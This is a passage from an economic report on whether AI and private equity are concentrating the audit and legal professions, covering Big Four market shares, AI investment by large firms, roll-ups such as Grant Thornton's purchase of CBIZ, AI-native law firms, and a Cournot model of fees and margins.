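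The Big Four still audit nearly all of the largest companies. In May 2026 Deloitte, KPMG and PwC each audited 25 of the 100 largest, EY audited 22, and other firms audited the remaining three (Bloomberg's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026)). That gives an HHI of about 2,360 by number of clients, well above the 1,800 above which US merger reviewers call a market highly concentrated.

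Umesh (2026) reported in *UK accountancy student numbers rise despite global decline* that in 2025 the five largest firms outside the Big Four audited nearly 18% of the FTSE 250, the 250 companies ranked below the FTSE 100, up from around 13% a year earlier. Some of the added clients may have come from smaller firms rather than from the Big Four. The 2024 figures for the FTSE 350 imply that all the firms outside the Big Four together already audited about 17% of the FTSE 250, assuming they audited as few FTSE 100 companies then as they do now. The number of registered audit firms in the UK fell by 9% in 2025 to 3,421, a loss of about 340 firms.

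The United States has a similar pattern, with a larger middle tier of firms. The Big Four earned 69% of the $18.7 billion in audit fees that companies reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for 2025, leaving about $5.8 billion for other firms. The Big Four's share has stayed near 70% for two decades (Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026)). They audit about 90% of "large accelerated filers", broadly the companies with at least $700 million of shares in public hands, while other firms audit most of the smaller ones (Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026)). The stable share is relevant to AI because the same two decades included cloud computing, data analytics and the first machine-learning tools for auditors. If those technologies favoured the Big Four, the benefit did not appear in their share of fees.

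### Why the largest audits were concentrated before AI

Mergers produced much of the concentration. Two mergers in 1989 reduced the "Big Eight" to six firms. Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand merged to form PwC in 1998, and Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron. No firm outside the Big Four has since grown enough to replace Arthur Andersen.

A multinational's auditor needs licensed staff in every country where the client has a large subsidiary, and those staff must work to the same method. The ten largest FTSE 350 audits account for 31% of the index's audit fees and average about £42 million each. A mid-tier firm would have to build much of the network needed for one of these audits before it had the client's fees to pay for it. AI can reduce the hours spent on each subsidiary, but a locally licensed auditor usually still has to sign the subsidiary's accounts.

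Size also helps a firm survive its mistakes. A £100 million claim would equal about 3% of annual revenue for a firm that brings in £3 billion a year, but a third for a firm that brings in £300 million. The risk of such a loss discourages smaller firms from bidding for the riskiest large audits. Grant Thornton retreated from large UK audits after fines for shortcomings and is now trying to return, according to The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation* (2026).

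In practice, the client's audit committee, a group of non-executive directors, chooses the auditor. Its members gain little personally from a cheaper audit, but shareholders would blame them if a less familiar firm missed a fraud. In 2024, 29 FTSE 350 companies changed auditor, all from one Big Four firm to another. No company left the Big Four in 2023 either. The FRC warns against reading too much into this, since only a few companies can switch in any year, but the pattern suggests that regular competition for contracts does not by itself bring in a fifth bidder. The FRC also finds that even the larger mid-tier firms struggle because they have less scale, expertise and access to investment.

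### Two studies of AI in audit firms

Economists have studied AI's effect on auditing mainly by counting AI workers in résumé data, as Babina and colleagues did for listed companies. *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) and *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) both use this method but reach opposite conclusions about jobs. Their data end in 2019, so they describe firms that built tools to find unusual ledger entries, long before anyone could pay to use a language model.

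| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 36 largest US firms, 2010–2019 | 648 offices of 163 US firms, 2011–2019 |
| Measure of AI | AI workers hired over three years, as a share of the firm's staff | Whether an office has hired an AI worker |
| Auditor jobs | 3.6% fewer after three years, 7.1% fewer after four | 4.3% more |
| Audit fees | 0.9% lower after one year, 2.1% lower after three | No sign of a fall |
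| Audit quality | 5.0% lower likelihood of a restatement | More accurate warnings about clients' survival and internal controls |

The figures from Fedyk and colleagues are the effects of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published, so fewer restatements mean that auditors caught more errors. The improvement came from the auditors' AI, not their clients'. The number of junior staff fell by 11.8% after four years, while Fedyk and colleagues found no significant loss among managers and partners.

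Their results also suggest that firms kept part of the saving. A firm with 3.6% fewer accountants and 2.1% lower fees would collect about 1.6% more in fees per accountant if it kept the same clients. The fee cut would save a client about $167,000 on an audit fee of $7.96 million, the median for S&P 500 companies in FERF's *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value* (2026).

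Law and Shen compared how offices changed after hiring their first AI worker with changes at offices that had none. They controlled for lasting differences between offices, national trends and conditions in each city. Hiring rose mainly among junior and mid-level auditors. Because growing offices might be more likely to hire AI staff, they also used the local supply of AI workers as an instrumental variable, and the result held.

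Law and Shen also point out that Fedyk and colleagues measured the growth of the workforce, and slower growth need not mean fewer auditors. A firm's size and its membership of the Big Four are also closely correlated, at 0.7, and when Law and Shen repeated the analysis, the link between AI and jobs depended on how they controlled for the two. This is a serious objection because the sample has only 36 firms, and four of them are far larger than the rest.

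The two studies could nonetheless both be right, because one compares firms and the other compares offices. Suppose a firm has 20 offices with 100 auditors each, and a tool built at headquarters lets every office manage with 95. Two offices also hire AI workers, win extra business and end up with 99 auditors. Law and Shen would find about 4% more auditors in those two offices than in the others, although the firm as a whole has gone from 2,000 auditors to 1,908. Fedyk and colleagues found much weaker effects on quality when they measured AI by office, which fits with a central team serving every office.

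Audit partners interviewed for both studies agreed that firms decide on AI investment centrally. Law and Shen's 11 partners said that local offices often decide whether to use the tools, while Fedyk and colleagues found AI staff concentrated in a few teams and locations. Central investment is a fixed cost, so it should favour the networks with the most offices. But both the Big Four and the other firms in the sample improved in quality, which suggests that a mid-tier firm could also benefit from AI. Neither paper reports an effect on market shares among its main results, and the earlier paper does not cover the smallest practices.

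### The Big Four's AI programmes and staff cuts

The Big Four were already spending heavily on technology before generative AI. Law and Shen cite a 2020 report that three of them had invested more than $9 billion in AI and automation. In 2023, PwC's US firm said it would spend $1 billion on AI over three years, KPMG committed $2 billion over five years to AI and cloud services with Microsoft, and EY launched an AI platform on which it had spent $1.4 billion. KPMG's commitment is $400 million a year, or about 1% of its global revenue. A firm with revenue of $4 billion would have to spend 10% of it to match that amount.

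Smaller firms can rent some of what this money buys. Deloitte said in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 staff, and a ten-person practice can subscribe to the same model. The larger firms' advantage comes from connecting the model to their audit software, their methods and their clients' ledgers, which is expensive and not included in a general subscription.

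Inspection results are some evidence that the Big Four are pulling ahead in quality. In 2025 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 8% of the Big Four audits it reviewed, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The rates at BDO and Grant Thornton, two mid-tier firms, were 34% and 33% (Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). EY attributes its improvement to $1 billion of spending on technology and talent, which doesn't show how much came from AI rather than better training or more staff. Inspectors also choose audits largely by risk, so the rates do not describe all of a firm's work. Finance professionals who responded to FERF's survey were evenly split on whether AI is improving audits. Whatever the cause, a gap this large gives cautious audit committees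 another reason to stay with the Big Four.

Staff cuts are harder to interpret. PwC cut about 1,500 US jobs in May 2025 and blamed unusually low staff turnover. Later that year its global chairman, Mohamed Kande, told the BBC that PwC would miss its target of adding 100,000 people by 2026, and pointed to AI as one thing that had changed since the firm set the target.

Moving work abroad can reduce domestic headcount in the same way. *Big Four's offshore audit model draws scrutiny from UK regulator* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the regulator is concerned about the Big Four's increasing use of overseas teams for audit tasks that need more judgment. Like AI, offshoring would remove mostly junior jobs, so a fall in graduate hiring could be due to either. Weak demand for consulting is another possible cause. In 2024 non-audit income did not grow at the UK firms of Deloitte and KPMG and fell by 5%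 at EY, while audit income rose at all three. Some of the remaining staff may move to newer services, such as checking clients' AI systems.

### Private equity and roll-ups

Mid-tier firms' ownership has changed much faster than their market position. Allan Koltin, a consultant to accounting firms, counts more than 40 private equity "platforms", the companies through which investors buy into the profession (Britton, 2026, *What Grant Thornton's acquisition of CBIZ actually signals*). About half are established accounting firms that took outside money. The rest are pure roll-ups, groups of small firms that keep their own names and cultures until the investors can sell the whole group.

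Koltin says roughly 20 of the 26 largest US firms outside the Big Four have taken private equity money, sold themselves or made a similar deal. That count includes sales to employee ownership plans, so it overstates private equity's role. Koltin also advises the industry for a living, but the broad picture is not in dispute.

Investors can profit from a roll-up without improving the firms. Suppose they buy ten firms, each with revenue of $10 million and profit of $3 million, for seven times profit, or $210 million. Larger firms often sell for a higher multiple, because they depend less on any one partner and more buyers can bid for them. If the investors then sell the combined group for ten times profit, they receive $300 million, a gain of $90 million. They may also try to raise fees or hold down pay, but this gain does not depend on either.

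### Grant Thornton and CBIZ

The largest deal so far joined two firms that were already big. In July 2026 Grant Thornton's US advisory company agreed to buy CBIZ, a listed accounting and insurance services company, with money from the private equity firm New Mountain Capital. The deal valued CBIZ at $5 billion including debt, or $55 a share, about 54% above its average share price over the previous 30 days. The sale closed on 2 November and is expected to make Grant Thornton the fifth-largest US accounting firm by revenue, behind the Big Four (Bramwell (2026), in *Grant Thornton Acquisition of CBIZ is a Done Deal*).

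The announcement listed faster "AI-enabled service delivery" as one of five reasons for the deal, and New Mountain's executives praised Grant Thornton's technology. It also mentioned a separate $1 billion investment in AI and other technology. That is about a quarter of the roughly $4 billion that the US company earned in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Grant Thornton US Inks Deal to Acquire Australia Member Firm* (2026), but only 13% of the combined group's revenue of nearly $7.5 billion. A larger group can therefore fund the same programme more easily, as the fixed-cost argument predicts.

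Still, Grant Thornton had announced the $1 billion investment before it agreed to buy CBIZ, so it evidently thought it could afford the investment without the deal. The other reasons it gave for the deal were wider services, industry expertise, better client service and greater capacity to invest in staff and technology. It gave no figure for the savings it expected from AI. Any buyer in 2026 has reason to mention AI to clients and recruits, so the merger announcement is better evidence of how firms present mergers than of why they want them.

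The deal's effect on competition depends on the client. A medium-sized company that might have invited both firms to bid now has one fewer choice. A large company may gain a more credible alternative to the Big Four, although Grant Thornton, with more than $5 billion of US revenue, is still much smaller than any of them. Some of Grant Thornton's other purchases hardly affect concentration. The US company has absorbed almost 20 other members of the Grant Thornton network and agreed to buy the Australian one. Australian clients will have as many firms to choose from as before, because the same firm will compete there under a different owner.

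### Why firms sell

According to Koltin, private equity began moving into accounting around August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. AI therefore cannot have started the move, although it may have kept it going.

Retirement is a simpler motive for selling. Partners normally expect the firm to buy them out when they leave, and the younger partners pay. If four of a firm's ten partners retire and each is owed $1.5 million, the remaining six must find $1 million apiece. An outside investor can pay the four at once and offer the six a share in the eventual resale. Retiring partners may also be reluctant to pay for AI they will not be there to use, and a sale solves that problem too, but the firm would owe the buyouts even without AI.

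Staff shortages also encourage mergers, since a firm that gets too few applicants can gain accountants by buying another firm. The number of accountancy students in the UK and Ireland rose by 0.9% in 2025 after several years of decline, but it was still falling worldwide. AI should weaken this reason to merge if it does some of the work that firms cannot find people to do.

Cheap borrowing helped at the start, when interest rates were close to zero. The deals continued after rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, so low rates cannot be the whole explanation. Investors also liked accounting for other reasons, including clients who return every year and margins that averaged around 30% in 2025.

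### Whether AI undermines the roll-up model

Koltin expects AI to reduce revenue at firms that do only compliance work, such as routine tax returns, because clients will pay less for it. If so, investors may have bought income that is about to shrink. The earlier roll-up shows how much the outcome for investors depends on whether costs fall too. Suppose 60% of its revenue and costs come from compliance work, and the investors borrowed half of the $210 million purchase price. The table leaves out interest and the profits earned before the sale.

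| Compliance fees | Compliance costs | Yearly profit | Sale at ten times profit | Left after repaying debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | $30 million | $300 million | $195 million |
| Fall 20% | No change | $18 million | $180 million | $75 million |
| Fall 20% | Fall 30% | $30.6 million | $306 million | $201 million |
| No change | Fall 30% | $42.6 million | $426 million | $321 million |

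The investors put in $105 million of their own money. They lose more than a quarter of it if fees fall but costs do not, and they do slightly better than originally planned if both fall. The danger for a roll-up is therefore that clients demand lower prices before the group has changed how its firms work. A pure roll-up is badly placed to change quickly, because firms that keep their own names and cultures probably keep much of their own software too. An established firm with one set of systems can introduce AI faster.

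AI could also lower the price at which the group sells. If the next buyer fears that fees will keep falling and pays only seven times profit, the investors in the first row only get their money back, before interest. A small firm that can rent good tools also has less need to join a group, although its retiring partners will still want to be paid.

The price offered for CBIZ suggests that at least one experienced investor does not expect AI to ruin mid-tier accounting. A less favourable reading is also possible, because the shares traded at only about $36 before the offer and New Mountain already had a large stake in Grant Thornton's success. Koltin thinks the deal reflected unusual circumstances and that firms able to add advice to cheaper compliance work will earn higher margins. Clients seem willing to reward such firms. In a Thomson Reuters survey that Britton cites, 78% of corporate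 clients rated quality improvements from AI as very important or essential, but only 6% said most of their providers were delivering them.

Private equity funds usually aim to sell a company within about five years, so the platforms formed in 2021 and 2022 are now coming up for resale. These sales will test the claim much better than the announcements made when investors bought the platforms, because they will show how much new buyers pay for groups that mostly do compliance work compared with groups that sell more advice.

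## Law: AI spending, mergers and AI-native firms

Of the three professions, law least fits the view that AI favours the largest firms, because its largest firms hold so little of the market. Roberts and Wilkins estimate that no firm receives much more than 1% of worldwide legal spending. The biggest US firms have gained share since 2019, but almost all of the gain went to Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins, and much of it came before legal AI worked well.

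### Market shares

US law offices earned $343 billion in 2022, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for Offices of Lawyers, All Establishments, Employer Firms* (2024). At recent growth rates of 4% to 8% a year, 2025 revenue would be between $385 billion and $430 billion, so the table uses an estimate of $400 billion. The firms' revenue comes from the Am Law 100, *The American Lawyer*'s ranking of the 100 highest-grossing US firms. The 2019 figures are from ABA Journal's *Gross revenue jumped 5% for top US law firms last year*, and the 2025 figures are from Above the Law's *The 2026 Am Law 100 Is Out, And Surprise* (2026) and LawFuel.

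| | 2019 revenue | Share of US market | 2025 revenue | Share of US market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkland & Ellis | $4.2 billion | 1.4% | $10.6 billion | 2.6% |
| Latham & Watkins | $3.8 billion | 1.3% | $8.3 billion | 2.1% |
| Four largest firms | $14.0 billion | 4.8% | $27.7 billion | 6.9% |
| 100 largest firms | $104 billion | 35% | $179 billion | 45% |

The shares are too high because the firms' revenue includes work in foreign offices and the Census total does not. If foreign work grew faster than US work, that also explains part of the increase. The market remains far from concentrated. Even if the 100 firms were the whole market, their HHI would be below 250, and the threshold for a highly concentrated market is 1,800.

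Size alone does not explain which firms grew most. Kirkland's revenue grew by about 150% from its 2019 level, and the 100 firms' combined revenue grew by 72%. DLA Piper and Baker McKenzie, the third and fourth largest firms in 2019, grew by only 47% and 25%.

Jae Um, a legal market analyst, finds faster concentration at the top. In an April 2026 podcast from the American Arbitration Association, *Jae Um on Power Rankings, AI, and the New Big Law Tournament*, Um says that six "apex predator" firms hold 24% of the Am Law 100 market, up from 16% ten years ago. The 24% must be a share of profit, which Um also mentions, because even the six highest-grossing firms earned only 20% of the group's revenue. The comparison also traces today's dominant firms back in time, and firms chosen that way will nearly always have gained share.

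The largest firms have higher shares of the work they want. Legal Evolution (2022) estimates that about 1,500 companies with more than $2.5 billion in revenue spend an average of $38.9 million a year on outside lawyers, or $58 billion in total. If Kirkland earned a third of its revenue from these companies, it would have about 6% of that segment. The spending estimate rests on a rule of thumb, and the one-third figure is an assumption because firms do not publish revenue by type of client.

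### What limits a law firm's size

Legal Evolution counted 163,655 US law firms in 2017. Part of the reason there are so many is that lawyers may not act against a current client without the client's consent, and the American Bar Association's Model Rules extend the ban to everyone else in the firm. These conflicts become more common as a firm's market share grows. If a firm advises 10% of large companies, and a typical dispute involves three other companies chosen at random, the chance that none of them is a client is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. If the firm advises 30% of large companies, the chance falls to 34%, so it would have to ask for consent or turn the work away in about two cases out of three. Clients often consent in deals, but much less readily in lawsuits. AI can speed up the search for conflicts but cannot remove them.

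Partners can also leave and take their clients with them, because US professional rules forbid firms from imposing non-compete agreements on their lawyers. The London firm Allen & Overy merged with New York's Shearman & Sterling in 2024 to form A&O Shearman, which started with about 800 partners. By September 2025 it had lost about 50 US partners, according to FOCUS Investment Banking's *Law Firm Mergers and Combinations* (2025). The firm may have wanted some of them to leave, since it had announced a 10% cut to its partnership.

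AI could loosen or tighten this limit. A system that stores what partners know would let the firm keep some of that knowledge when they leave. But partners who can rent good AI tools need less support from a large firm, so they can more easily leave to start a small one.

Lawyers must also be admitted in each state or country where they practise, so a firm that wants to grow across borders must hire or merge with local lawyers. Ownership rules in most US states limit the capital that firms can raise. Making contracts cheaper to draft does not relax these rules, which is a reason to expect AI to change who does legal work sooner than it produces a legal equivalent of the Big Four.

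### What the largest firms spend

In May 2026 Kirkland announced that it would spend $500 million over three to four years on its own AI platform. That is $125 million to $167 million a year, or 1.2% to 1.6% of its 2025 revenue. Its revenue rose by about $1.75 billion in 2025, more than three times the programme's total cost.

Kirkland is building a platform that holds its records and working methods and runs on other companies' language models, rather than training its own. The platform can switch between models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland's $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026). More than 250 of the firm's lawyers are helping, including about 100 equity partners, who share in its profit. Kirkland's chair, Jon Ballis, argues that widely available tools raise the floor for everyone, but "we don't get hired for the floor" (LawFuel).

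The lawyers' time may be a large hidden cost. If the 250 lawyers gave a tenth of their time, Kirkland would forgo about $64 million of billings a year, based on its average revenue of $2.5 million per lawyer. That is roughly half of a $125 million yearly budget. Kirkland has given no target for its return, and it did not tell Bloomberg Law what it would do if rivals could soon rent something as good.

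Other firms are taking different routes:

- Freshfields works with Anthropic, which may sell the resulting products to rival firms, whereas Kirkland's contracts forbid its suppliers to do so (Legal IT Insider).
- Clifford Chance and Crowell & Moring have built tools on OpenAI's models (Bloomberg Government).
- Simmons & Simmons built its own platform, Percy, which 87% of its fee earners used within a year of its launch in late 2023.
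- Morgan & Morgan, the largest US firm representing people who sue, has committed at least $1 billion to technology alongside its own platform, MX2, according to LawFuel's *Morgan & Morgan Bets $1 Billion On Its Own AI* (2026).

In fund formation, the legal work of setting up an investment fund, a firm's lead in AI may be short. Kirkland launched a tool for its funds practice with the data company Palantir in mid-2026. By late October, Latham was developing fund formation tools with Harvey (Lewallen, 2026, *Latham teams up with Harvey to develop AI fund formation tools*). A&O Shearman plans to sell its own AI tools to other firms, including some for fund formation. If it does, a mid-sized firm could buy a tool the same as, or close to, the one Kirkland paid to build.

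Many firms are also large enough to build their own AI systems. On the earlier assumption that a system costs $100 million a year and saves 5% of revenue, a firm breaks even at $2 billion in revenue. In 2024, 27 US firms had more revenue than that, according to *The 2025 Am Law 100*. Fixed costs this large could give those firms an advantage over the rest without helping the top four in particular.

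### What a 25-lawyer firm could pay

The next table gives every firm Kirkland's rate of spending, 1.2% of revenue. It assumes that a 25-lawyer firm earns $500,000 per lawyer.

| | Revenue | AI budget at 1.2% | Budget per lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkland & Ellis | $10.6 billion | $125 million | $30,000 |
| Average Am Law 100 firm | $1.8 billion | $21 million | $16,000 |
| 25-lawyer firm | $12.5 million | $150,000 | $6,000 |

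The average Am Law 100 firm would have to spend 7% of its revenue to match Kirkland's total, and the 25-lawyer firm would have to spend ten times its revenue. Um hears that some large firms already spend up to 2% of revenue on AI, so firms that mostly license their tools may be spending a larger share than Kirkland does.

For the small firm, $6,000 per lawyer is $500 a month, which is ample for a general-purpose model but perhaps not for specialist legal software. *Big Law's AI spending blitz threatens to crowd out smaller firms* (Balakrishnan, November 2025) quoted Canadian lawyers who found specialist tools too expensive. Jennifer Allen, a partner at a Toronto boutique, said that much of the technology made sense only for a big firm. The founder of another small firm complained that AI vendors approach large firms as partners and seldom call small ones. In 2026 model companies released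 legal products, some of them included in ordinary subscriptions, so price is probably a smaller obstacle now.

Small firms do seem to trail large ones in using AI. Balakrishnan cites a 2025 report from Clio, which sells software to solo and small firms, saying that these firms used to adopt new technology before large firms but have been slower to adopt AI. Clio suggests that they may lack the resources. SurePoint's *2025 State of the Legal Industry Report* (2026) found that 63% of mid-sized firms had formally adopted generative AI. Figures for formal adoption can miss lawyers who use a chatbot privately, and a three-lawyer practice may never adopt anything formally.

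Returns do not rise steadily with size either. Balakrishnan reports Thomson Reuters data in which mid-sized firms got high returns on AI, while small and large firms lagged. Debbie Weinstein, a partner at an Ottawa firm of about 25 lawyers, was not worried about being crowded out, because her clients are entrepreneurs who do not want a national firm.

### Mergers and the reasons for them

The consultancy Fairfax Associates counted 40 law firm mergers in 2020, the low point of recent years, and 71 in its record year (Above the Law's *Climbing Back To The High Of Law Firm Merger Mania*). It counted 59 in 2025, 18% more than in 2024. At that rate, mergers remove about one in 2,800 of the profession's more than 160,000 firms each year.

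The pace of mergers seems to have held up in 2026. Law360's *Mid-Law Led The Way On 1st Quarter Law Firm Mergers* counted 25 announcements in the first three months, and mid-sized firms were the buyers in the vast majority. Fairfax counts completed mergers rather than announcements, so the two series cannot be combined. In July Hogan Lovells and Cadwalader completed the largest law firm merger so far. The new firm has revenue of more than $3.6 billion (Cox (2026), in *Hogan Lovells Cadwalader completes largest ever law firm merger*), about a third of Kirkland's. Weil and Willkie ended their merger talks in October, although Weil is still looking for a merger partner (Winter (2026), in *Weil and Willkie end merger talks*).

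Bankers and consultants mostly give reasons other than AI for law firm mergers. Citigroup surveyed more than 200 firms and found that demand grew by only 1.9% in the first nine months of 2025, while firms raised their rates by 9.6%. Citi's Gretta Rusanow said that when demand is slow, a firm that wants to outgrow its peers has to "buy that growth" (Bloomberg Government, *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds*, 2025). Kristin Stark of Fairfax pointed to clients who want deeper expertise and more lawyers available (The Indiana Lawyer, *Rise in law firm mergers expected to continue*, 2025).

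AI is among the reasons for law firm mergers, but it ranks below others. According to Best Law Firms' *Law Firm Merger Boom in 2026?*, Citi suggests that larger firms can invest in technology faster, and lists this beside new markets and competition for talent. In November 2025, Perkins Coie and Ashurst agreed to merge, citing the need for a larger firm that could invest more in AI and hire specialists. But generative AI cannot explain the 56 mergers that firms completed in the first three quarters of 2018, nine more than in the same months of 2025.

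The savings from sharing an AI system are also small compared with the risks of a merger. Suppose two average Am Law 100 firms each plan to spend $21 million a year on similar systems. If they merge and build one system, they save $21 million a year. At a 40% profit margin, losing partners who bill $53 million a year would cancel that saving. Eleven partners billing $5 million each would exceed that total, and A&O Shearman lost about 50 partners in the United States.

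In England, where outside investors can own law firms, private equity firms have begun combining regional practices, as they did with accounting firms. LawFuel's *Private Equity's Legal Buying Spree Continues With Second Acquisition* (2026) describes one such group, Adeptio, which is buying firms in the Midlands.

### What AI-native firms sell

The clearest price comparison is for Covenant, a six-lawyer firm that reviews limited partnership agreements, the contracts between a private fund and its investors. It charges roughly 90% less than the traditional price, according to Roberts and Wilkins. Its customers are the investors, who may sign many of these agreements a year. Crosby reviews routine commercial contracts for companies. Carta Law, formerly Avantia, does high-volume work for asset managers and says its clients include 30% of the world's largest funds.

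Norm Law's potential clients include Blackstone, Vanguard and Citi, which are among the investors that have put more than $140 million into its parent, Norm Ai. Norm Ai recruited Mike Schmidtberger to chair the firm. He had chaired the executive committee of Sidley Austin, the sixth-largest US law firm. Manifest OS raised $60 million at a valuation of $750 million to run its own AI-native firms. Its chief executive, Dan Mishin, says it chose not to sell software to established firms because many depend on billing more hours.

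These sums reflect investors' hopes rather than work the new firms have won, and no revenue figures yet show established firms losing business to them. Ninety-four of the Am Law 100 firms increased their revenue in 2025. Eric Dodson Greenberg, the Cox Media general counsel, expects AI-native firms to take routine work but calls them "largely unproven at scale" (Bloomberg Government).

However, revenue figures might miss the early losses. Suppose a traditional firm charges $20,000 to review a fund agreement and Covenant charges $2,000. If each of Covenant's six lawyers handles 250 agreements a year, Covenant earns $3 million and displaces up to $30 million of work at the traditional firm's price. The displaced work is less than 0.02% of the Am Law 100's revenue. Removing 1% would take about 60 firms of Covenant's size, and even that loss would look like slightly slower growth.

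Some clients will not need a new firm. Um describes a company lawyer who did a $10,000 project with a tool that costs $20 a month. The law firm that would once have done the project never learns that it lost the work, and in some practices "the phone just stops ringing". Um's examples come from early adopters and do not represent most clients.

### Whether the middle is shrinking

Several people in the profession predict that the largest firms and the specialists will grow while the firms between them shrink. In *What Australia's disappearing middle means for the legal market* (Doraisamy, 2026), Nick Humphrey of the Australian firm Hamilton Locke describes an "hourglass", with one- and two-partner boutiques at one end and global alliances at the other. Alison Laird of Australia's College of Law expects firms to split between those that do volume work cheaply and those that sell expertise.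 Laird argues that AI lowers the price of routine work, that clients now separate routine work from complex work, and that costs are growing faster than revenue at firms with no clear advantage in either.

US revenue growth gives the prediction mixed support. The table compares the ten largest firms of 2025 with the rest of the Am Law 100. The last figure is approximate because a few firms enter and leave the ranking each year.

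| | Revenue growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kirkland and Latham | 19% |
| The next eight firms | 11% |
| The other 90 firms | 13% |

Kirkland and Latham are widening their lead over the other firms in the ranking, but the next eight firms grew slightly more slowly than the 90 below them. Those 90 firms still earn far less than the largest. Profit per equity partner was $11.1 million at Kirkland and $677,000 at Wilson Elser, which ranks around 100th.

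Specialist firms have done well without being large. Wachtell, a New York firm known for takeovers, has only 272 lawyers but had revenue of $5.1 million per lawyer in 2025, twice as much as Kirkland. Susman Godfrey, a litigation firm with 226 lawyers, came second, and its revenue per lawyer rose by 20%. Both firms were famous long before generative AI, so their results are weak evidence about new boutiques that depend on it.

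Mid-sized firms are gaining hours but losing revenue share. According to Roberts and Wilkins, demand for them rose by nearly 5% in late 2025, compared with less than 2% for the Am Law 100, as companies moved routine and moderately complex work to cheaper firms. But small and mid-sized firms' revenue grew by only 5.1%, according to a survey of nearly 4,900 firms summarised by Good2bSocial, a marketing company, while the Am Law 100's revenue has been growing by about 13% a year. Most of that difference comes from the large firms' rate increases. If clients eventually resist those increases, the large firms will also have lost hours to cheaper firms.

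AI could still lead large firms to compete for mid-sized work. According to Um, Julie Jones, the chair of Ropes & Gray, has said AI might let the firm take on middle-market matters that did not fit its business before. Suppose a mid-sized firm charges $100,000 for a matter that would cost a large firm $150,000 to staff. If AI halves that cost, the large firm can bid $90,000 and still earn $15,000. It would take the matter only if its lawyers had no better-paid work, and with rates rising by almost 10% a year, many of them have some.

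Laird thinks accounting has already gone through this split, because the Big Four gave up small and medium-sized audits to concentrate on more profitable work. But in Britain smaller audit firms picked up many of the clients they dropped. If the largest law firms give up routine work in the same way, mid-sized firms that can do it cheaply with rented AI are well placed to take it.

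## What larger market shares would mean for fees, pay and lobbying

If AI helps the largest professional firms grow, clients could pay less because those firms' costs have fallen, or more because they have fewer firms to choose from.

### Lower costs and higher prices

Economists often use the Cournot model as a benchmark for the link between concentration and prices. In this model, firms sell an identical service, each decides how much of it to supply, and the price settles where clients buy the whole amount. Extra supply pushes the price down on everything a firm already sells. That costs a large firm more than a small one, so large firms hold back more and earn a higher margin:

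(P − cᵢ) / P = sᵢ / ε

Here P is the price, cᵢ is firm i's cost of producing one more unit and sᵢ is its market share as a fraction. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. The average margin, weighted by market share, equals the HHI (as a fraction between 0 and 1) divided by ε. If the HHI is 0.2 (2,000 on the usual scale) and the elasticity is 2, the average margin is 10%.

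Those numbers fit a market of five equal firms, each with a cost of $90 and a price of $100. The table shows how the model's predictions change from that starting point if the elasticity stays at 2.

| | Price | HHI | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal firms with a cost of $90 | $100 | 2,000 | 10% |
| AI cuts one firm's cost to $72 | $96 | 3,125 | 15.6% |
| AI cuts every firm's cost to $72 | $80 | 2,000 | 10% |
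| Two of the five firms merge, with no saving | $103 | 2,500 | 12.5% |

When only one firm has the AI, it takes half the market and the HHI rises by more than 1,000 points, yet clients pay 4% less. They would pay 20% less if every firm had the AI. The merger raises the HHI by only 500 points, but clients pay 3% more.

The merged firm would have to cut its own cost for each extra piece of work from $90 to $80 to keep the price at $100. Sharing the fixed cost of an AI system would not lower that cost, which is the only one that affects the price in this model. Two firms that merge to split a $100 million bill could therefore earn more without charging less.

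### Why the formula fits the professions poorly

The legal market as a whole has an HHI of about 100 at most, so with an elasticity of 2 the formula predicts an average margin of about 0.5% at most. That is hard to reconcile with how sharply US law firms raised their rates in 2025 despite slow growth in demand. Narrower segments are more concentrated, but few firms publish the figures needed to measure that concentration.

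The formula does not work for audits, because listed companies must buy an audit and demand hardly falls when the price rises. The HHI for audits of the UK's 100 largest companies is about 2,360, measured by number of clients. If the elasticity were 0.2, the formula would give a margin of 118% of the price, which is impossible. In practice, auditors limit their fees because clients could move to a rival, not because they could go without an audit.

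The model also assumes that clients can compare what they are buying. Few clients can judge legal advice or an audit, and some take a low fee as a sign of poor quality, so an efficient firm may gain little by cutting its fees. Long relationships also give a firm power over its existing clients, regardless of its market share. Records of what clients paid are better evidence than a prediction from the HHI.

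### Audit fees after private equity investment

The most detailed evidence on fees comes from private equity's move into accounting. Abramova and Barrios (2025), in *Financializing the Professions*, linked more than 3,600 private equity deals between 1999 and 2024 to records of mergers, hiring and audit fees. They measured the effect on fees using audits of employee benefit plans, such as company pension plans. These audits are highly standardised, so a higher fee is unlikely to reflect a different service.

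*How Private Equity Is Quietly Rewriting the Rules of Professions* (Barrios, 2026) reports that, for the same auditor and the same plan, fees rose by roughly 7–12% within a year of the investment and by 20–30% within three to four years. The estimates come from synthetic difference-in-differences, a method that compares fees after the investment with those of a comparison group, giving the most weight to plans whose fees had previously moved in the same way. After three to four years, a plan that would have paid $20,000 would pay between $24,000 and $26,000.

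Barrios considers market power the most plausible explanation for the fee increase, because the rules for these audits changed little and the clients were stable. But partners may have been undercharging clients they had known for years, and the new owners may have stopped this. In that case, the firm was using power it already had, and fees could have risen even if no rival had disappeared. The 20–30% estimate also covers only plans that kept their auditor. It leaves out any that moved to a cheaper one, so the average increase across all clients may have been smaller.

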